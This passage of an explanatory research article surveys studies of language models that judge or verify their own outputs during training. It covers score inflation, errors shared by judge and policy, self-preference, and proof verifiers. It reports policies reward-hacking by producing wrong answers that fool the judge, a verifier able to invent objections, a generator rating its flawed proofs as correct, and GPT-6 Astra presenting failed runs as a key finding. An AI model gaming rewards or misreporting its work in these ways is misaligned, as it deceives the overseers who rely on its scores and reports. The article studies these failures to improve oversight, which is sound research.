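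Judge training also made the model give higher scores. When successive versions of the model scored the same answers, all written by the starting model, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The increase probably came from the model judging its own verdicts. In cases where one verdict won, the model preferred the verdict that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. DPO then trained the judge to give high scores.

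A uniform rise in scores does not affect DPO, but as scores approach the maximum, the judge has less room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that this made the scores level off sooner. The judge also stopped improving, which the paper attributes partly to another bias, a growing preference for whichever verdict came first.

### Why a self-score rises

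Suppose a model accepts 60% of its own answers before a round of training and 85% afterwards. To find out how much of the rise comes from the answers and how much from a more lenient judge, developers can save the old model and have both versions judge both sets of answers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60% | 68% |
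| New judge | 75% | 85% |

The old judge's acceptance rate is 8 points higher on the new answers than on the old ones. Because the judge is the same, this difference must come from the answers. The new judge's acceptance rate on the old answers is 15 points higher than the old judge's, which must come from the change of judge. Most of the 25-point rise in the self-score therefore reflects a change in judging.

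This test does not show whether either change is an improvement. The new answers may be more correct or only more convincing. The new judge may accept more wrong answers, or it may have stopped rejecting right ones. To find out, developers need ground truth. If a is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the acceptance rate is

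p = at + (1 − a)f

Better answering raises a, better judging raises t or lowers f, and reward hacking raises f. Scores from the model itself give only p.

The runs in which Zhou saw acceptance rise while accuracy stayed near 20% show how these measurements work together. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems per round and judged them without seeing the correct result. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou checked the final answers against ground truth that neither training nor the judge used. In the mildest of three runs, the figures were:

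- before training: 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.72
- after training: 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.92

Accuracy and the share of right answers the judge accepted hardly changed. The whole increase came from the judge accepting more wrong answers, 91% instead of 65%.

The cause could still have been a more lenient judge, because the judge had changed along with the policy. Zhou therefore had the original model judge the new answers to 128 test problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training. Most of the rise came from the answers, which had become more convincing without becoming more correct. When Zhou replaced the self-score with ground truth and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the difference between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that the self-score, not DPO, caused the problem.

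The conditions favoured reward hacking. Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. Acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy, so this gap has less room to grow when the policy is more accurate. When the policy reasoned before answering and solved 84% of a different set of problems, the gap after training was only about nine points. The outcome also varied between runs. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in both roles, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, without a significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

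Zhou could prevent the hacking by having the judge solve each problem itself before using the policy's answer. When the prompt only told the judge to recompute the solution, the judge accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. It could see the policy's answer in both cases. Zhou also used a version of this check as the reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

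This remedy depends on the judge being good at the task. The model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge, but only about 20% when it answered as the policy in the restricted format. This gave the judge a large advantage, even though both roles used the same base model. A policy that could reason as freely as its judge would often make the same mistakes, and the check would miss them. On programming problems, Zhou didn't train the policy and instead selected the answer the judge rated highest out of 16. Writing its own solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but misled one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

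### Player and referee in one model

Other researchers still have the model judge itself, but base part of the training on outside information. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frozen judge creates a "competence mismatch", because the policy improves while its judge stays the same. It trains one model as both "player" and "referee" in the same run. DeepSeek reports a similar arrangement for V4.

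The training mixes three kinds of data. On mathematics and programming problems, the model answers and an automatic check provides the reward. On labelled preference data, the model scores several answers, and the reward is the agreement between its ranking and the known one, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the correct order is A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, two of the three pairs are right and τ is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers and then scores them all in a single prompt, and these scores are the reward. Training includes open-ended requests only after 100 steps, when the model has had some practice scoring answers.

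With Qwen2.5-7B, the combined model won 44.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o, while the model trained with a separate frozen judge won 42.2%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the combined model scored 16.5% and the other scored 12.1%. With Qwen3-8B, the advantage in mathematics disappeared, with averages of 39.6% and 39.8%. A frozen judge was therefore a small handicap in these runs.

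Lu and colleagues measured judging on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs with known preferences:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Problems with automatic checks, self-scored requests | 62.4 |
| Labelled preferences, self-scored requests | 84.7 |
| Labelled preferences, problems with automatic checks | 85.2 |
| Labelled preferences only (the separate judge) | 83.6 |

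The best of these mixtures contains no self-scored requests, so the model's success as a judge did not come from rewarding itself. Without labelled preferences, it judged barely better than the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that labelled preferences are probably essential at the start. They give no RewardBench score for the equal mixture of all three kinds of data, which produced the 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2. They also don't report how well the judge assessed the model's own answers as training went on.

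### Software agents that rank their own attempts

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed a model that judged its own work throughout training. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tried to fix bugs in real software projects, and each project's tests determined whether a fix had worked. The model made eight attempts at each task. If all eight failed, they received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them under ordinary training.

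In the new method, the model compares its failed attempts two at a time and picks the one that made more progress. It sees the correct repair while judging but not while working on the task. The comparisons raise or lower an attempt's reward by at most 0.15, while passing the tests earns 1, so a failed attempt can never earn more than a successful one.

After 400 steps, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 32.1% when it learned from the project tests alone. In a shorter run, random bonuses of the same size brought no improvement, which suggests that the rankings carried useful information.

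Every ten steps, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, an outside model, judge 200 of the pairs that the model in training had compared. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Macro F1 gives both possible verdicts equal weight, and guessing scores about 0.5. Agreement fell somewhat late in training, while the model's success at the tasks continued to improve.

This may mean that the model improved faster at answering than at judging, but the pairs may also have become harder to rank. The 200 pairs came from the current policy each time, and as the policy improved, its failed attempts may have become more alike and harder to rank even for a judge that had not changed. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues would have needed every version of the model to judge the same early pairs as well. Agreement with Kimi K2.5 is also an imperfect measure of judging,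 because Kimi K2.5 can be wrong. The rising task scores are little evidence of the judge's quality, because the tests supplied most of the reward and would have kept the training on course even if the rankings had become useless.

### A judge that grades its own reasoning

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) removed all outside labels from the reward, but the model they trained was itself a judge. The judge reads an answer and a rubric, reasons about whether the answer meets each criterion, and writes YES or NO for each. A copy of the judge then grades this reasoning, and the grade is the reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

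In an early version, the copy also answered YES or NO. Training that made the judge say YES more often had the same effect on the copy, which then gave higher rewards. The problem largely disappeared when the copy gave a score from 0 to 4 instead. These are the changes between steps 10 and 100 for Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy measured on human-verified labels:

| Copy's grade | Share of YES verdicts | Reward | Accuracy |
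|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.465 → 0.698 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.484 → 0.656 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The reward rose in both runs but rose more in the one where the judge learned nothing, so choosing a version by reward alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

Even the better version did not improve indefinitely. The researchers checked two things on 100 human-verified prompts: the accuracy A of the judge's verdicts and the average error e of the copy's grades, as a fraction of the scale. They combined them as

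V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3

Training compares two grades at a time, so their errors can add up to twice the error in a single grade. V peaked near step 130 and then fell because the copy's grades became less accurate. These labels did not affect the reward, but the researchers used them to choose which version of the model to keep.

| Test | Start | Near the peak of V | End (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
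| Hard criteria, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the hard criteria kept rising to the end. A developer who relied on this test alone would have trained for too long, even though the test used human-verified labels from outside the loop. The decline after the peak was much smaller in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Gemma model, so it may depend on the model or on the length of the run.

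Updating the copy during training raised accuracy on the hard criteria, which reached only 62.7% when a frozen copy of the starting model graded the reasoning. A frozen 27-billion-parameter grader gave 73.1%, about the same as the updated copy, which was a third of its size but improved along with the model it trained. The larger grader did better on summaries but worse on medical answers.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trained a judge without human labels. It rewarded the judge for agreeing with a combination of its own majority verdict and its verdicts from earlier rounds, and for giving consistent explanations. Qwen3-8B's average score on five outside benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after reinforcement learning on labelled data.

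These two studies provide the clearest evidence that a model can become a better judge by rewarding itself, since both checked its judgments against outside labels. But the answers it judged came from other models or existing datasets, and no policy was learning to exploit the judge at the same time. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues used their finished judge to choose preference pairs for a 27-billion-parameter policy, which then improved slightly on three benchmarks. That policy trained on a fixed set of pairs, so unlike the policy in Zhou's experiment, it could not search for the judge's mistakes over repeated rounds.

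## Measurements of errors that judge and policy share

A model that judges itself has the same misconceptions in both roles. A separate judge made from the same base model may share many of them, even if it is larger or better trained than the policy. A judge with high overall accuracy can still miss the mistakes its policy makes, and the reward depends on whether it catches them.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

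Suppose a policy answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 60 right. Two judges each answer 80 correctly, so both are more capable than the policy. Each judge accepts an answer if it matches the judge's own. With only two possible answers, a judge gives a wrong verdict exactly when its own answer is wrong, so both judges are right in 80% of their verdicts.

The first judge's errors are independent of the policy's. Eight of its 20 errors fall on questions the policy also got wrong, compared with 18 of 20 for the second judge, which resembles the policy.

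| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 86% | 76% |

The second judge accepts more than twice as many wrong answers, but its overall accuracy is just as high because it rejects fewer right ones. A judge with independent errors would need an accuracy of only 68% to filter the answers equally well.

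Shared errors are also especially likely to affect training, because the policy makes them often and the judge accepts them. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, these errors have high exposure from the start.

### Judges prefer models that resemble them

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

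κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what independent models would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has m options, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

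A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. In the example above, c_exp is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The first judge agrees with the policy on 56 questions, which gives κ = 0. The second agrees on 76, which gives κ = 0.20/0.44 = 0.45.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models of 7 to 72 billion parameters mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw no reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

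Part of the overall correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and to between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones. More capable judges therefore seem to favour similar models less, but they still favour them. Goel and colleagues note that these are only correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

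*When Does Verification Pay Off?* examines the wrong answers that judges accept. It compares the written solutions of 12 models, using numerical summaries of their meaning to measure how similar they are. Judges accepted more of another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar, both within and between model families. Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

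Training Qwen models to reason at length widened this difference and made them worse at rejecting their own wrong answers. The Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A model that misses an error on its first check is likely to miss it again on a second.

Models can also prefer their own work in tasks without a single correct answer. When Hong tested models on Epoch AI's work, they preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment so little room to write that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If a judge missed the same error, it would reward the policy for this finding.

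It is uncertain whether such preferences fade as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. Goel's larger judges were less biased, but that result concerns bias toward similar models rather than toward the judge's own answers.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

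Choosing a judge from another developer may help less with the most capable models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

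Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

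They also estimated how much different features add to this agreement. Among the 349 open models on Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. Agreement rose by about 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, which includes many proprietary models, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy added about 13.5. Capability therefore seems to matter more, and model family less, on HELM than among the open models.

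Choosing models from different developers also doesn't guarantee that the models differ. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

The same pattern appears when models act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several judges choose the better of two answers and calculated the correlation between their errors. These are the averages on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

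| Pair of judges | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Two frontier models from different developers | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A panel of n judges is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation, so these three are equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. The correlation in the last row is low partly because small models make many errors that frontier models don't.

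Hossain and colleagues preregistered the prediction that small open judges would share more errors within a model family than across families. On RewardBench, the judges shared slightly more errors across families, but the prediction held on a second dataset, UltraFeedback. In another comparison, two judges trained from the same Qwen model with only the random seed changed had more strongly correlated errors than different models did, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 compared with an average of 0.24.

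Some apparently shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, they would account for about a quarter of the apparent errors of a judge with 92% measured accuracy, and nearly all good judges would be marked wrong on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model, built for making decisions. Shared training could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions among the human raters or disagreement between them, and the data could not separate these explanations.

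### Checking one's own proofs

A model may check work better than it produces it, even if it has the same blind spots in both roles. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and similar competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended problems such as proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions and judged 58% of the steps correct.

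Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the best problem-solvers.

However, a judge needs only a little skill to beat the solver in this comparison, because accepting every step would already match the solver's accuracy. The marking rules also help the judge, because they count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on it, the solver scores 30%. A judge that notices this one mistake can score 100% by accepting the first three steps and rejecting the rest.

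Many of the 29 judges in the full test were poor at rejecting wrong steps. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but also 86% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 90% of the wrong ones. Judges that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better at rejecting wrong steps, so a judge may need some ability to solve a problem in order to check its solution.

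Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, harder than its own. Gemini's trouble with its own work may therefore reflect subtle mistakes rather than blind spots shared by judge and policy. Both judges caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. This supports using a judge more capable than its policy, though part of the advantage is that a weaker policy's errors are easier to see.

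### Answers from newer models

A judge can lose accuracy when a new generation of models makes different mistakes. Singh and colleagues saw this with judges that chose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The judges had trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, while the newer models solved 42–50%.

When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer answers instead, eight of nine did worse on the older answers than on the newer ones. The judges were generally better at judging the kind of answer they had trained on, which suggests that the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Training on newer answers also made the judges 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on older ones.

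Unfamiliar questions reduced judges' accuracy more than unfamiliar models did. In 17 of 18 settings, judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, and the average loss was about five points. So a developer who tests a judge on familiar questions may overestimate its accuracy, even if all the answers are new.

### How training changes the overlap

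None of these tests shows which errors a policy will make after training against the judge. Training can introduce new errors, so the overlap measured beforehand may be a poor predictor of the overlap afterward.

In the example with 100 questions, suppose the policy always gives the right answer on 60 and tries both options on the other 40. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the 60 right answers, all eight samples receive the same score, so GRPO doesn't change the policy. On the other 40 questions, the policy learns whichever answer the judge accepts. It ends up wrong only on questions that both it and the judge got wrong at the start, so its accuracy rises to 92% with the first judge and 82% with the second.

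If the policy instead tries both options on every question, it eventually learns to copy all of the judge's answers, including the errors on questions the policy used to get right. It therefore ends at 80% with either judge. The initial overlap makes no difference here, although it matters greatly in the first case. A developer cannot determine from a test before training how widely the policy will search.

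Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models of 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained on the task. Over 15 language tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the models that supplied the labels. They improved more on tasks where the two models' errors were less similar. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was weaker, at −0.35, after accounting for the difference in accuracy. This suggests that a less capable model can improve a more capable one if it has learned different things. But the labels were fixed and no judge scored new answers, so the larger models had no opportunity to find answers that a judge would wrongly approve.

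When a policy can search for outputs that fool the judge, the judge's model family predicts less reliably whether it will be fooled. In Wang's runs, a Qwen judge was harder for a Qwen policy to fool than Llama and OLMo judges of similar size were. The Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge from another developer. Some errors seem to fool judges from several families.

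### Another family or a stronger judge

If two judges are about equally capable, the one from a different model family than the policy is probably the safer choice. It is more likely to notice the policy's recurring mistakes, and most of the evidence from fixed tests supports this. But the advantage is limited. In the example, having fully independent errors makes up for at most 12 points of lower accuracy, and the errors of a judge from another family are never fully independent.

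A much stronger judge from the same family is often better than a weaker one from another family. In Goel's study, larger judges were less biased towards similar models, and on hard proofs a weak judge accepts almost everything, regardless of its source. Switching to another developer's frontier model may help little, because frontier models' errors are about as similar across developers as within one. A small open model shares fewer of those errors but makes too many of its own to replace a frontier judge.

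Adding such a model to a panel can still help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six frontier ones, majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety questions. On RewardBench, however, the three frontier models from different developers scored higher without the small judges, at 93.3%.

A developer can use a modest number of expert-labeled answers to estimate what share of the policy's wrong answers each candidate judge accepts, instead of relying on the judge's model family. With 100 wrong answers, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two judges in the example apart. To find 100 wrong answers, experts would have to label about 250 answers from a policy that is right 60% of the time, or about 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time.

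## Experiments that retrain the judge or give it more computation

A judge that evaluates the policy's answers well at the start of a run may do so less well a few hundred steps later. Developers can retrain the judge on the policy's newer answers or spend more computation on each verdict. Both approaches have improved results in experiments. But retraining requires accurate labels for the newer answers, which are hard to get once the policy is more capable than the people and models that could label them.

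### A verifier for mathematical proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to maintain the generation–verification gap while their proof generator learned to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A program can compare final answers but cannot check such proofs. Models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, lists the issues it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

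R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by 1 if the response has the required format and by 0 if it doesn't.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof is flawed, the verifier earns full reward for the right score even if it invented its objections. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges the verifier's objections. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its own rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

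R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A correct score that rests on an invented objection now earns little or nothing. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, whose ratings were part of the verifier's reward. Some of the rise may therefore come from the verifier learning to exploit the meta-verifier's errors.

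### A generator that starts from the verifier's weights

In each round, the team trains the verifier, copies its weights to start the generator, and then trains the generator with GRPO to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a version of the model that combines the skills of verifying and writing proofs. Because the generator starts as a copy of the verifier, the verifier's advantage as a judge has to come from the generation–verification gap.

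When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too. The generator adds an analysis and a score s′ to its proof. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and a meta-verification of the analysis gives a rating m. For a response in the right format, the reward is

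R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A perfect proof that the generator correctly rates as perfect earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, and nothing if it rates it as perfect. A proof with minor errors can earn 0.62 if the generator acknowledges them, and at most 0.50 if it denies them. Acknowledging errors always increases the reward, but writing a better proof increases it more. The scheme still depends on the verifier, because a proof with a fatal flaw can earn the full reward if the generator rates it as perfect and the verifier misses the flaw.

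### Labels from repeated verification

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and mathematicians needed more time to label new proofs. The team replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the model makes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
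3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no attempt turns up a valid issue, the proof receives a 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The labelled proofs become training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate.

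A verifier can produce labels that are better than its own single verdicts, as an example with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose it detects a certain flaw in 40% of its attempts. A majority vote over nine attempts would catch the flaw only 27% of the time, less often than a single attempt. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, nine attempts catch it 99% of the time. But if the verifier also raises a false objection to a correct proof in 5% of attempts, nine attempts would wrongly reject 37% of correct proofs. If meta-verification confirms 90% of the genuine objections and 10% of the false ones, rejecting a proof only when an objection is confirmed catches 98% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejects only 4% of the correct ones.

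Meta-verification lets the team act on an objection that appears in only a few attempts. It is also easier than finding objections, because it only requires checking one that has already been stated.

Checking a proof more times does not help if the verifier never detects the flaw. The proof passes every time and receives a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. The generator starts from the same weights and is rewarded for whatever passes, so such flaws could become more common with each round.

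### Who graded the results

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part credit for another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive with it on the harder half | Experts |
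| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad | Proofs improved over up to eight attempts | DeepSeek's verifier |

In the three contests at the top of the table, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The experts graded the proofs that the model had rated highest. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the unsolved problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that the final model could tell correct proofs from flawed ones on these 24 problems, even after training against its own kind of verifier.

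The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because only DeepSeek's model was trained to satisfy the verifier that did the grading. Shao and colleagues also report no run with a frozen verifier, so the expert grades are evidence about the whole procedure, and it remains unclear how much of the success came from retraining the judge.

### Critics and rubrics that go out of date

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, did make a comparison with a frozen model. In their experiments the second model is a critic that gives advice, and it does not set the reward. The policy attempts a task, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop, and an outside scorer rates the attempt s₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic, which starts from the same model as the policy, writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong. The policy tries again with each diagnosis in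 its prompt. If the new attempt scores s₁, the critic's reward is

r = ln((1.1 − s₀)/(1.1 − s₁))

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. The larger reward encourages it to look for the small faults that remain when the policy is already good. GRPO updates both the critic and the policy throughout the run.

These are the average scores over four kinds of task:

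| Policy | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. It lowered scores the most in simulated science experiments, where the smaller policy scored 68.6 with a frozen critic and 79.1 without one. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the policy's failures at early, middle and late stages of training, and found that the most common kinds of mistake changed.

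However, the frozen critic had never trained on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the trained critic's advantage came from learning the tasks and how much came from keeping up with the policy. In the shopping task, though, the run with the frozen critic started well and fell behind later, which suggests that its advice went out of date.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though without changing any model's weights. Its agent improves by revising its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). In each round, the model turns the agent's recent failures into criteria for good behaviour, then marks which runs met each criterion without seeing whether they succeeded. The criteria that best distinguish successes from failures, up to ten of them, guide the next revision. The agent adopts a revision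 only if it does clearly better on a separate set of tasks.

With a Qwen3.5 model of 35 billion parameters, the agent's average success on new tasks was 53.7% when the rubric changed every round. Success was 45.8% with no rubric and 44.4% when the agent kept its first rubric, about the same as the original agent's 44.2%. The first rubric came from the agent's early failures, so it was relevant at the start. In tasks based on office work, keeping the first rubric lowered success from 40% to 34%, while the changing rubric raised it to 52%. In information retrieval, the two rubrics did almost equally well, at 29.2% and 30.8%.

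Both studies used task outcomes to determine what counted as an improvement. Outdated guidance could waste effort, but the policy or agent could not earn credit by fooling the model that gave the guidance. A judge that falls behind is likely to do more harm when its own scores are the reward.

### Judges trained on the policy's own answers

Researchers at Meta trained policies on the judge's scores and varied the judge's training data. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem in a separate set, and gpt-oss-120b labelled them as correct or incorrect. The judge learned from 18,774 of these labelled answers, earning a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The policy then trained on the judge's scores, without reference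 answers. The last column gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions:

| Judge | Whose answers it trained on | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No judge training | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The policy's | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | No judge training | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B's | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B's | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | The policy's | 43.4 |
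| gpt-oss-120b | No judge training | 41.3 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter judge helped only when it trained on the policy's own answers. Judges trained on other models' answers also became more accurate on that kind of answer, but not on the policy's. Training with the best judge produced a better policy than training with gpt-oss-120b, the model that had supplied the judge's labels. Whitehouse and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages, and scores on single competitions vary by several points, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

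Training raised the smallest judge's accuracy on held-out answers only from 56.6% to 56.9%, while the 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 70% to 81%. Whitehouse and colleagues take this as evidence that a large capability gap is essential. A simpler explanation is that the small model could not learn to judge these problems, even from good labels.

Meta's project summary, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, describes the project's aim as training the judge on answers as close to the policy's as possible. But Meta trained the judge only on answers generated before the policy's training began, then kept it frozen for up to 1,000 steps. These runs therefore show the value of matching the judge to the policy at the start, but not the value of updating the judge later.

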